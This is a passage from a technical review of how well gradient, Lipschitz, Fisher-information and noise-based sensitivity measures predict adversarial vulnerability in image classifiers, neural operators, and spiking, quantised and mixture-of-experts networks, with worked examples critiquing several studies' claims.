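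| (4.1, 2) | (4.2, 4.1) | 2.20 | 144 | 0.007 |

The output's condition number is lower at (4.1, 2), yet a perturbation about one twentieth as large, relative to the input, is enough to change the class. The logits there are large but almost equal. This problem affects both μ2 and μ∞, so it could explain why both correlations are weak but not why one is weaker than the other. Beerens and Higham did not plot the same 1,000 perturbations against the margin's condition number, which would show how much of the weakness this problem explains.

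Figures from Xu and Sivaranjani suggest that the margin matters a great deal. They trained a network with a penalty on its Jacobian, then computed upper bounds on its local Lipschitz constant around 20 MNIST images. In balls of radius 1/2, the bound was 59.96 for every image, so all the variation in the guaranteed distances they calculated from it came from the margins. Those distances ranged from 0.00017 to 0.0174, a factor of about 105, or 7.5 if one image with a tiny margin is excluded. In the smallest balls, of radius 1/256, the bounds ranged only from 5.5 to 9.7. True slopes may vary more than these upper bounds do. Xu and Sivaranjani did not compare the distances with the smallest successful attack on each image, so their figures don't test whether these measures predict adversarial vulnerability.

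Neither study shows whether these measures predict vulnerability in a network with kinks. Beerens and Higham attacked two such networks, one with ReLU in place of tanh and a convolutional network with ReLU and max pooling, using 100 images, but they reported no correlation between the condition number and the size of the attacks for either network. Changing to ReLU made little difference to the sizes of the perturbations. The convolutional network was harder to attack with unrestricted perturbations, but most images remained just as vulnerable to the componentwise attack. They reported that the missing derivative of ReLU at zero caused no problems. When they repeated the attacks on the tanh and convolutional networks with Jacobians estimated from finite differences with a step of 0.001, the results were essentially identical. This suggests that the Jacobian was still useful for finding attacks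 despite the kinks.

A weak attack would reduce the correlation if it overestimated the smallest perturbation by different amounts for different images. That is probably a minor problem here, since the normwise attack found slightly smaller perturbations than DeepFool and projected gradient descent (PGD). The restriction to correctly classified images also matters, because although a misclassified image has a distance to the decision boundary, crossing the boundary may correct the mistake.

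### Which networks are easiest to attack?

The case for gradient norms as a measure of whole networks goes back to Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They started from the training loss instead of the logits. To first order, an attacker who may change the input by ε in some norm can raise the loss by

ε · (dual norm of the loss gradient)

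where the dual norm is Euclidean for a Euclidean limit and the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ limit, as in the gradient estimate. They trained many convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods at various strengths, and measured the share of images whose class PGD could change. Plotted against the average loss gradient, the networks fell almost on a single curve, whichever training method had produced them.

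They also proved that, before training, this first-order vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs for a wide class of ReLU networks. To test whether vulnerability also grows with input size after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. Gradient norms and vulnerability rose with image size, while accuracy did not change, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the rise. Strong adversarial training largely removed the dependence on image size.

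The conditions favoured this close relationship. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, less than a sixth of the usual 8/255, so the linear approximation had to hold over a shorter distance. Several of the training methods also penalised the loss gradient directly. The loss gradient also depends on the margin as well as the slope. With two classes, its length is (1 − p)·‖∇g‖, where p is the probability of the correct class, so it is small when the network is confident in that class.

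That dependence on confidence can also mislead. At (2, 1) the example network gives class 1 a probability of 0.731, and the loss gradient has length 0.85. If we multiply both logits by 10, every decision stays the same, but the probability rises to 0.99995 and the loss gradient shrinks to 0.0014. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that rescaling the weights changes the loss but not the decisions. Networks with the same architecture and training loss may have similar scales, but we have less reason to expect this of different architectures.

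*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares different architectures. It uses the spectral norm of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the predicted probabilities change as the input changes. With two classes this norm is p(1 − p)·‖∇g‖², so it too combines slope and margin. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the norm, but rescaling the logits does. Multiplying the example network's logits by 10 lowers the norm at (2, 1) from 1.97 to 0.045.

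They averaged the norm over CIFAR-10 images for four networks, and separately averaged its reciprocal. They compared both averages with an estimated Lipschitz constant and with the success rates of two attacks, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), each with 20 steps:

| Network | Lipschitz estimate | Mean Fisher norm | Mean reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
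| ResNet18 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG16 is the most robust network in every column, but the order of the other three varies. The mean Fisher norm gives the same order as the Lipschitz estimate, and the mean reciprocal gives the same order as CW. Under PGD, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 is the most vulnerable of the four. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because they had used CW in training. This is a weak reason, because a measure said to be independent of the attack should match more than one attack. PGD also succeeded far more often than CW, so if both attacks had the same limit, the CW figures badly understate the vulnerability of all four networks.

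The sample may also be too small to rank the networks reliably. Zhang and colleagues give a sample size of 500, but their percentages seem to come from much smaller samples. The transformer's 39.39% and 96.97% match 13/33 and 32/33, and VGG16's 14.29% and 55.95% match 12/84 and 47/84. They may have started with 100 images and attacked only those each network classified correctly. In that case, the transformer's accuracy was 33% and VGG16's was 84%, and an inaccurate network's few correct answers probably have small margins. With samples this small, the CW difference between the transformer and ResNet18 is less than two standard errors.

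A few very confident predictions can also dominate the mean reciprocal. If 99 images have a Fisher norm of 1 and one has a norm of 0.0000001, the mean reciprocal is about 100,000.

Zhang and colleagues also include a column for CLEVER, but they define the score as a gradient norm. Their comparison therefore omits the margin, which the original score divides by the estimated Lipschitz constant.

Differing norms probably also explain why both attacks succeeded more often on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet than on one trained on CIFAR-100, even though the ImageNet network had the lower Lipschitz estimate (0.17, against 0.29). An attack that may change each pixel by up to 8/255 has a Euclidean length of up to 1.7 on a 32 × 32 colour image and 12.2 on a 224 × 224 one. If the ImageNet network used the standard 224 × 224 size, multiplying the Lipschitz estimate by this length gives about 0.5 for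 CIFAR-100 and 2.1 for ImageNet, which matches the order of the attack success rates. ImageNet also has ten times as many classes, so there are more wrong classes whose scores could exceed that of the correct one.

Ranking networks by their worst-case constants may reflect pairs of inputs that never occur in practice. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs networks and pairs of inputs for which the ratio of output change to input change grows exponentially with depth. For random Gaussian perturbations, neither the median ratio nor the 95th percentile grew exponentially. The experiment with random perturbations did not test attacks, so it doesn't show how vulnerable such networks are near real data.

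### Attacks that change only a few inputs

The measure had to match the attack in a study of networks that have no classes. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, attacked four networks that predict pressure and velocity throughout a heat exchanger from 102 numbers describing the conditions at its boundary. The attacker wants to maximise the relative change in the output, so the problem of the missing margin doesn't arise. All four networks had errors between 1.3% and 1.5% on clean data, so differences in accuracy do not distort the comparison.

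The attacker could change only a few of the 102 inputs, within physical limits, and used a search method that needs no gradients. An attack succeeded if it changed the output by more than a set percentage. To explain the results, Roy and colleagues looked at the columns of the Jacobian. The length si of column i measures how strongly input i alone moves the whole output. They defined an effective number of sensitive inputs,

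d_eff = (Σ si)² / Σ si²

which is 1 if a single input has all the influence and 102 if all inputs have the same influence. The table gives success rates for a threshold of 30%.

| Network | d_eff | Mean column length | 1 input changed | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.32 | 0.0022 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
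| MIMONet | 31.93 | 0.0023 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

Neither column of the Jacobian data alone predicts the success rates. MIMONet has the longest Jacobian columns on average but was the hardest to attack with three changes. The Frobenius norm would not have helped either, because its approximate value, calculated from the table, is between 0.030 and 0.042 for all four networks and is largest for MIMONet.

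Roy and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends on both the concentration and the magnitude of the sensitivity. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that d_eff inputs have equal influence and the rest have none. The attacker's reach with k changes is then the sum of all column lengths, multiplied by k/d_eff, or by 1 if k is larger than d_eff. With three changes, the reach is 0.056 for S-DeepONet, 0.031 for POD-DeepONet, 0.022 for MIMONet and 0.021 for NOMAD. With one change, POD-DeepONet has the largest reach, 0.030. The calculated reaches rank the networks in the same order as the success rates for one, three and ten changes, except that they do not distinguish NOMAD from MIMONet. The calculation also explains why POD-DeepONet hardly became more vulnerable when the attacker could change more inputs. Roy and colleagues add that this network builds its output from only 32 fixed patterns,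 which limits how far the output can move.

The Jacobian also helped predict which inputs the attacks would change. Among the 100 values that describe heat flow along the wall, the correlation between the length of an input's Jacobian column and how often the attack chose that input was 0.99 for S-DeepONet, 0.57 for NOMAD and 0.50 for MIMONet. It was −0.47 for POD-DeepONet, but these inputs have practically no influence on that model's output, so it made little difference which of them the attack chose. Random changes within the same limits rarely worked. With three of S-DeepONet's inputs changed, they succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the search.

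This is better evidence for a sensitivity measure than the comparison of image classifiers, but Roy and colleagues developed their two-factor explanation after seeing the results, and it covers only four networks. The order also depends on the threshold. When a 20% change in the prediction counts as success, S-DeepONet is the least vulnerable to a single change in the input, at 51.9%, while the calculation puts it second. Roy and colleagues also measured how far the prediction moved from its original value, and some of that movement may be correct because the real flow changes when the inlet velocity does.

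### Does a change in training make a network safer?

A training method can lower a sensitivity measure without making the network harder to attack by the same amount, or at all. CondLR and RobustDLRT, for example, control the conditioning of the weight matrices, but neither consistently outperformed standard training under attack. A measure is also easy to lower if the network doesn't have to be accurate. A network that returns the same logits for every input has a Jacobian of zero and no adversarial examples, but with ten equally common classes it classifies only about 10% of the images correctly.

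Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet18 before and after adversarial training with the CW attack. The mean Fisher norm fell by 66%, from 2.38 to 0.82, and CW's success rate fell by 68%, from 93.64% to 29.60%. They present the similar percentages as support for their measure. But the Fisher norm grows with the square of the slope, and its square root, which ranks inputs in the same order, fell by only 41%. Neither percentage should be expected to equal the fall in a success rate. PGD's success rate fell by only 13% and was still 86.67% after training. The fall in the Fisher norm therefore correctly predicted lower vulnerability, but the size of the improvement depended mostly on the attack.

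Xu and Sivaranjani compared their penalised MNIST network with one of the same architecture trained in the standard way. They attacked both with 40 steps of PGD at eight Euclidean radii and calculated Lipschitz bounds for balls of the same sizes. The penalised network had the lower average bound and the lower failure rate at every radius:

| Radius | Average bound, standard / penalised | Failure rate, standard / penalised |
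|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 / 60.0 | 9.65% / 4.25% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 / 7.4 | 1.95% / 1.87% |

They conclude that the bounds closely align with robustness. The network with the larger bound does fail more often, but the ratio between the bounds does not match the ratio between the failure rates. At the smallest radius, one bound is 2.4 times the other while the failure rates are almost equal. At the largest radius, the bounds differ by a factor of only 1.3, but the standard network fails more than twice as often. The failure rates level off just below 2% as the attack shrinks. Both networks had at least 98% accuracy without an attack, so most of the failures at small radii are probably ordinary mistakes. If we subtract the failure rates at radius 1/256 as an estimate of these mistakes, the attack of radius 1/2 caused about 7.7% of images to fail in the standard network and 2.4% in the penalised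 one.

For both networks, the bound and the failure rate rise with the radius. The true values of both can only increase with the radius, so this is not evidence that one predicts the other. The informative comparison is between the two networks, but the penalty acted directly on the Jacobian, so a smaller bound was to be expected.

Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, used a better definition of error under attack, comparing each prediction for a perturbed input with a numerical solver's answer for that same input. They trained networks to solve Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Standard training gave an error of 3.27% on clean inputs and 12.15% under attack. Adding randomly perturbed examples raised the clean error to 3.97% but reduced the error under attack to 4.53%, so choosing between these two networks by clean error alone would have favored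 the more vulnerable one. A layer that compresses and reconstructs the input, combined with extra training data at the weak points that attacks had found, lowered the clean error to 1.21% and the error under attack to 0.83%. They report no Jacobian measurements for these networks, so the experiment does not test whether d_eff or any other sensitivity measure could have predicted the gains.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes changing only the last layer, replacing the usual linear classifier with one that picks the class whose centre is nearest to the network's internal features. Wang measures sensitivity as a logit shift, here the relative change in a class's score, and shows that the linear scores are almost always more sensitive than the distances when there are many features. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 with the distance classifier kept high accuracy under a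 small gradient attack, while the accuracy of the linear version collapsed.

The relative change in a score cannot explain this difference, however, because the two kinds of classifier can have the same decision boundaries. The squared distance from features z to a centre w is ‖z‖² − 2z·w + ‖w‖². The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so choosing the nearest centre gives the same result as a linear classifier with weights 2w and bias −‖w‖². For example, with centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), moving the features from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.15, 0.15) produces a tie under both rules. The linear score for the first class, z·w, falls by 25%, while the distance to its centre grows by only 7%. The distances look less sensitive because they contain a large part that all the classes share, just as the logits did after we added 100 to each. Any real gain in robustness would have to come from the features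 that the two networks learned.

The measured gain also depends on how strong the attack was. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that researchers commonly use AutoAttack for reliable comparisons because robustness depends strongly on what the attacker is allowed to do. Wang's full method goes beyond the simple distance classifier by making a hard choice of class inside the network. Wang warns that standard gradient attacks would make this version look more robust than it is, and so supplements AutoAttack with attacks on several substitute models.

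## What can be measured when a network contains steps or hard choices?

When a path crosses a kink, the slopes along it still add up to the total change in the output, so the steepest nearby Jacobian limits that change. When the path crosses a step, the slopes leave out the jump. For example, the staircase function h(x) = ceil(10x)/10 rises from 0.4 to 0.5 as x moves from 0.35 to 0.45. Its derivative is zero everywhere on that path except at 0.4, where it doesn't exist, so adding up the slopes gives a change of zero.

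The usual measures therefore give opposite results. On the flat part of any step, the Jacobian is zero, so the relative condition number is zero and the gradient estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is infinite, which would mean perfect robustness. But the ratio of output change to input change is unbounded across an edge, so any region containing an edge has an infinite Lipschitz constant, and the certificate m/L is zero. Clarke's construction doesn't help, because all derivatives near the edge are zero, and so are their limits. Neither result depends on the height of the steps, so these measures can't distinguish harmless 8-bit rounding from rounding to a single bit.

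### The dispute over CLEVER

CLEVER estimates a local Lipschitz constant from gradients at random points. In 2018, Goodfellow showed that this can fail when a network contains a step function. The counterexample is f(x) = g(h(x)), where g is an undefended network and h rounds its input to 255 levels per unit. The rounding makes f about as easy to attack as g, but the gradient of f is zero between steps, where random samples almost surely land. CLEVER therefore estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and gives f the maximum score, which is the radius of the ball it samples from.

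One objection is that CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and f is not one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. If the ramps cover a fifth of each stair, their slope is 5, and a single sampled input has a 20% chance of landing on one. Narrower ramps are steeper, and a sampled input is less likely to land on them.

This repair is less practical with many inputs. For an ImageNet classifier, CLEVER's 512,000 samples per image contain about 77 billion pixel values. At least one of these values will probably land on a ramp unless the ramps cover less than about 10⁻¹¹ of each stair, which is too narrow for 32-bit arithmetic to resolve. The plain staircase avoids this problem because automatic differentiation returns a derivative of zero for rounding at every input.

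Goodfellow also argued that on a digital computer every function is either constant or not Lipschitz, because all numbers are rounded. This is true if the input can vary continuously. If the input is rounded too, there are only finitely many inputs, so the largest ratio of output change to input change is finite, though possibly very large. A more practical worry is that a sigmoid unit can saturate until its gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER may then give a good score, and the user can't tell from the score whether the network is robust or the gradient has vanished.

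Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and that it can handle rounding with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. The network still rounds its input when it computes the output. But because h(x) is close to x, backpropagation treats the rounding layer as the identity:

gradient of g(h(x)) at x ≈ gradient of g at h(x)

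They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images, skipping any that the network misclassified. One transformation reduced each colour channel from eight bits to three, and the other applied JPEG compression at 75% quality. The table gives average scores for three choices of target class, along with the average size of a successful Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Target class | No transformation | Three-bit colour | JPEG | Attack size |
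|---|---|---|---|---|
| runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28% instead of sending them to the maximum, so the reply shows that a known rounding layer need not inflate CLEVER scores. The experiment can't support Weng and colleagues' other conclusion, that the transformations don't increase the network's intrinsic robustness. Their method leaves the transformation out of the gradient, so the score would have stayed about the same even if rounding had protected the network.

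The score is also not a lower bound for the network with rounding. Three-bit colour maps the 8-bit values 32 to 63 to 32, and the values 0 to 31 to 0. Lowering a value of 32 by one level therefore lowers what the classifier receives by 32 levels. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 4,100 of the 150,528 inputs have values where this kind of drop occurs. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.102 can lower about 680 of them by one level each. This moves the classifier's actual input by about 3.3, which is 32 times the distance implied by the stand-in gradient. Weng and colleagues give one attack size per target class, not one per transformation, so their table doesn't show whether attacks on the transformed networks succeeded below the scores.

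The example network shows the same error on a small scale. Suppose a rounding layer raises each input to the next multiple of 0.1. It rounds (1.95, 0.95) to (2, 1), where the margin is 1. The stand-in gradient has norm √10, so the estimated distance to the decision boundary is 1/√10, or about 0.316. But moving the input by 0.292, to (1.8, 1.201), changes the prediction to class 2, because the rounded input is then (1.8, 1.3) and the logits are 1.0 and 1.1. The stand-in gradient therefore overstates the safe distance by about 8%.

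A valid certificate has to allow for the stairs. If they are q wide, rounding adds less than q to the change in any one input, so with d inputs a perturbation of Euclidean length r moves the rounded input by less than r + q√d. Let m be the margin, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin of g over a ball of radius R around h(x). The class can't change while

r ≤ (the smaller of m/L and R) − q√d

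For the rounded example network, this gives 0.316 − 0.141 = 0.175, which is below 0.292. For three-bit ImageNet images, q√d is about 49, so the certificate is useless. If the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately (the maximum norm), we subtract only q, provided that L uses the same norm. For 8-bit rounding, q is 1/255, which is small compared with an attacker's limit of 8/255.

Both the stand-in gradient and this certificate require the user to know where the rounding is, which the user does not know in Goodfellow's silent failures. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) collects warning signs that don't require this knowledge. One is a large gap between weak and strong attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step adversarial examples had 71% accuracy on clean images, 77% under a single-step attack of 8/255 and 0% under AutoAttack. No one had deliberately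 added steps to this network, so gradients can become misleading without them. Gomes also proposed the average gradient norm as a metric, expecting larger norms to indicate masking, but a staircase has zero gradient, so this metric would not flag it.

### Spiking networks

Every neuron in a spiking network contains a step function. The neuron keeps a running total, called the membrane potential, and adds its weighted inputs to it at each time step. In many models the potential also decays over time. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron outputs a 1, called a spike, and the potential resets. Otherwise the neuron outputs a 0.

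Suppose a spiking neuron has a threshold of 1, no leak and a reset to zero, and runs for four time steps. With a constant input of 0.5, its potential reaches 1 at the second and fourth steps, so it spikes twice. With a constant input of 0.49, it first passes the threshold at the third step and spikes only once. The spike count jumps at inputs of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and is flat everywhere else.

To train such networks, researchers usually keep the step when computing the output but replace its derivative during backpropagation with a smooth bump centred on the threshold. They call the result a surrogate gradient. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) reviews this approach and several ways of smoothing the neurons themselves.

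Gygax and Zenke (2024) show in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* that a surrogate gradient equals the exact derivative of a single neuron's average output under two conditions. The neuron must fire at random, with a probability that rises smoothly with its potential, and the bump-shaped surrogate must match the slope of that probability.

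In a network with several layers, the surrogate gradient can have the wrong sign. Gygax and Zenke give an example with four sigmoid units, all with steepness 100, so that a true derivative exists for comparison. One unit feeds two others, which push the output in opposite directions. The true derivative with respect to the first weight is positive, but the surrogate derivative, computed with steepness 25, is negative. That weight and the input affect the output only through their product, so swapping their values gives the same error in the derivative with respect to the input.

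They also integrated the surrogate gradient around a closed loop in the space of weights and got a nonzero result, whereas the gradient of any function would give zero. The surrogate is therefore not the gradient of any smooth network. Its size is also partly arbitrary. A sigmoid surrogate of steepness β has the value β/4 at the threshold, so doubling β multiplies the derivative along a path through three neurons at threshold by eight, although the network hasn't changed. A condition number computed this way therefore depends on the user's settings.

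In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of surrogate affects attacks. They ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, on the same networks with different surrogates. The table gives the share of correctly classified images for which the attack succeeded. HIRE is a training method meant to make spiking networks robust. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.031 for the first two networks and 0.0062 for the third.

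| Surrogate | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 with HIRE, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| arctangent | 94.6% | 95.4% | 79.7% |
| piecewise linear | 89.9% | 95.9% | 72.5% |
| sigmoid | 78.8% | 37.9% | 61.2% |
| rectangle | 75.1% | 94.9% | 43.8% |
| piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 26.2% | 81.2% |
| fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 80.8% | 67.4% |

The piecewise exponential surrogate was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on the HIRE network, so no single surrogate is reliable. Attacks using the surrogate from HIRE's own training method succeeded on only 68.0% of the CIFAR-100 images. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025) therefore attacks each image using surrogates of several shapes and widths until one attack succeeds. This gives a better estimate of robust accuracy, but still only an upper bound.

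### A bound that leaves out the jumps

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, claim to bound the effect of an attack on a spiking network. They start from a sound definition, the largest squared change in the output when the input moves by at most ε. Their bound is

largest squared change ≤ ε²·‖J‖² + smaller terms

The proof uses a Taylor expansion with second derivatives, so it only applies to smooth functions. A spiking network is not smooth, and its true Jacobian is zero wherever it exists. Wang and colleagues treat ‖J‖ as if it came from surrogate gradients, but a Taylor expansion of one function doesn't hold with the derivative of a different function.

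A single neuron can violate the bound. Suppose the neuron has a threshold of 1, its potential equals its input, and the input is 0.999. Raising the input by 0.002 makes the neuron spike, so the squared change in its output is 1. With a triangular surrogate of height 1, the leading term of the bound is only about 0.000004, which is 250,000 times smaller than the actual squared change.

A second theorem in the paper treats the network as affine within each region where the same neurons spike. It bounds the change in output using the largest matrix norm among the regions the attacker can reach. The proof compares only inputs in the same region, so it omits the jumps between regions. If the output is computed from the spikes, it is constant within each region because the spikes are fixed there. Every matrix is then zero, and the theorem would imply that no perturbation changes the output.

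The paper's formula for random noise is correct. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ disturbs a potential V, and θ is the threshold, the probability that the neuron's output flips is

P(flip) = 1 − Φ(|V − θ| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With θ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the probability is 16% at V = 0.9 and 2.3% at V = 0.8. This supports the idea behind their training method, which pushes potentials away from the threshold and adds noise to the neurons.

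Pushing potentials away from the threshold also shrinks the surrogate gradients, which can weaken a gradient attack without making the network more robust. The results suggest that this accounts for part of the gain. On CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, the method raised accuracy from 14.1% to 51.4% under a single-step attack, but only from 0% to 0.45% under 40 steps of PGD. Combined with regularised adversarial training, it kept a clear advantage after 40 steps, with 33.1% accuracy against 14.2%. On CIFAR-100, its lead over an earlier method under Auto-PGD shrank from 4.5 percentage points after 7 steps to 0.3 after 40. An attack with several surrogates, like that of Schmolli and colleagues, would be a better test.

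### Quantised networks

A quantised network stores its numbers with few bits. Steps appear when the network rounds its input or the values passed between layers, and they occur where one of these values crosses from one rounding level to the next. Rounding only the weights creates no steps, because the weights stay fixed while the input varies.

The usual substitute for the derivative is the straight-through estimator. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) describes it as replacing the rounding function's derivative, which is zero almost everywhere, only during the backward pass. The simplest form, which Weng and colleagues use, treats rounding as the identity.

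*AERIAL* (2026) tested whether such gradients hide weaknesses in networks that classify brain recordings. It compared a 32-bit version of one network, EEGNet, with a simulated 8-bit version. With perturbations limited to 0.005, a direct attack on a version quantised after training left 22.57% accuracy. Perturbations made for the 32-bit version and transferred to the 8-bit one left 22.78%. The transferred attack was slightly weaker than the direct one, but it should have been clearly stronger if rounding had masked the gradients.

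This is good evidence that 8-bit rounding didn't cause masking here, but both attacks follow gradients, so they could miss the same adversarial examples. The result may not hold for networks with one or two bits, whose steps are much wider relative to the perturbation.

### Expert routing

In a sparse mixture of experts, a router scores several subnetworks, called experts, and sends each input only to the k experts with the highest scores. The output can jump where two experts tie for the last of these k places. If k = 1 and the network doesn't weight the expert's output, the jump is the difference between the two experts' outputs. For example, if one expert computes x and the other −x, and the router switches between them at x = 1, the output jumps by 2, although the slope has absolute value 1 on both sides.

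During training, backpropagation treats the selection as fixed. According to *ProbMoE* (2026), gradients reach the router only through the weights it assigns to the selected experts. A Jacobian computed this way is correct while the selection stays the same, but it doesn't capture how the output would change if the router switched to another expert.

The distance to the jump is easier to find than its size. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines a routing margin, the gap between the k-th and the next-highest score. The selection can't change while every score moves by less than half this gap. If the scores are linear, with gi = si·x, the exact distance to a tie in the router's input space is

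the smallest value of (gi − gj) / ‖si − sj‖ over selected experts i and unselected experts j

This is the formula for the distance to a linear decision boundary, applied to the choice of expert.

*L2R* (2026) measured how often routing changes under random noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02 on the router's input, the top expert stayed the same 97.4% of the time for a standard linear router, but only 67.3% of the time for one that first compresses its input to a few dimensions. Replacing the compressed router's unbounded scores with a more stable scoring function raised this to 98.5%. These figures don't measure how much the output changed when the top expert changed.

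Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, found that how much a routing change affects the output can matter more than how often the routing changes. Adversarial attacks on their ImageNet models often changed the routing, yet the models were more robust than ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. The experts were apparently redundant enough that switching between them did little harm.

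Their theory explains when it would do harm. They analyse a smooth version in which every expert contributes in proportion to its softmax probability. With two experts at a tie, the router contributes a term to the slope of size

¼ · |f1(x) − f2(x)| · ‖s1 − s2‖

where f1 and f2 are the experts' outputs. The term is small if the experts agree at the tie. If they disagree, it grows without limit as the router's weights grow and the smooth choice approaches a hard one.

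*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) removes the jumps by blending in extra experts only when their scores are within ε of the k-th. This makes the network continuous, but its output still changes by the same amount over a short distance. For small ε, the result is the same as Goodfellow's ramp, with a steep slope that random samples rarely land on.

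### Measures that need no derivative

Three measures avoid the problem by comparing outputs at a stated distance. The first is the largest output change within a radius r:

D(x, r) = supremum of ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ over all ‖d‖ ≤ r

Wang and colleagues start from the square of this quantity. For the staircase h at x = 0.35, the middle of a stair, D is 0 for r below 0.05, 0.1 for r from 0.05 up to 0.15, and 0.2 for r from 0.15 up to 0.25. The ratio D/r is at most 2, and it approaches 1 as r grows, because over large distances the staircase approximates the line h(x) = x. At the edge x = 0.4, D is 0.1 for any r above zero, up to 0.1. In a large network, computing D is as hard as finding a minimal adversarial perturbation, so attacks give lower bounds on D and certificates give upper bounds.

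The second measure, noise sensitivity, is the probability that random noise ξ changes the output:

NS(x) = P(f(x + ξ) ≠ f(x))

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changes the staircase's output 1.2% of the time at 0.35 and 31% of the time at 0.39. The average over all positions on a stair is 16%. Noise sensitivity ignores the size of the change, which isn't a problem for a predicted class but makes it unsuitable for numerical outputs. If the staircase has 255 levels per unit instead of 10, the same noise changes the output 92% of the time, though usually by only a few hundredths or less.

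Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, apply noise sensitivity to spiking classifiers whose input values are each 1 or −1. They flip each value with a small probability ν and average over inputs. For one neuron with random weights and an input that stays constant over time, they prove that the chance that the output changes is at most proportional to √ν. Their bound for deeper networks is very loose. With three layers, it contains ν to the power 1/128, which is still 0.97 when ν = 1/28.

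They also trained three-layer spiking networks and flipped up to 28 of the 784 inputs on average for MNIST images. Training made the predicted class less sensitive to these flips than it was with random weights. Sensitivity fell less on CIFAR-10, where the network also fitted its training data less well.

A network can have low noise sensitivity and still be easy to attack. In a majority vote over 784 random inputs of 1 or −1, flipping each input with probability 1/28 flips 28 inputs on average and changes the result about 12% of the time. An attacker who chooses which 28 to flip can change the sum by 56, twice its standard deviation, and so reverse the result about 95% of the time.

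The third measure replaces the network with its average output under Gaussian noise and takes the slope of that average:

fσ(x) = E[f(x + σZ)], with gradient E[f(x + σZ)·Z] / σ

where Z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The formula for the gradient contains no derivative of f, so it holds for functions with steps. For the staircase, every edge contributes a bump to the slope:

slope = Σk φ((x − k/10)/σ) / (10σ)

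where φ is the standard normal density and the sum runs over all whole numbers k. The table compares the three measures at three inputs.

| Input | Derivative | D(x, 0.02) | NS, σ = 0.02 | Smoothed slope, σ = 0.02 | Smoothed slope, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 0.39 | 0 | 0.1 | 31% | 1.76 | 1.01 |
| 0.40 | none | 0.1 | 50% | 1.99 | 1.01 |

With noise of half a stair's width, the smoothed slope is almost exactly 1 everywhere. With less noise, the slope depends more on the position within the stair. As σ shrinks to zero, the slope returns to the two useless answers, tending to zero inside each stair and to infinity at the edges. A smoothed slope therefore means little unless σ is reported with it, and σ should match the noise expected in the network's actual inputs.

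For a single spiking neuron, a matching surrogate gradient computes the same smoothed slope as at one step. In deeper networks the two differ, because backpropagation can't average the whole network at once. Gygax and Zenke point out that the derivative of the average is not the average of the derivatives, which is zero for a network of steps.

The smoothed gradient of a whole network therefore has to be estimated by sampling. Subtracting f(x) from each sampled output reduces the random error without changing the average. With this subtraction, if the network is roughly linear at the scale of the noise, the relative error is about √(d/n) for n samples and d inputs. For an ImageNet classifier, reducing the error to 10% would take about 15 million evaluations per image.
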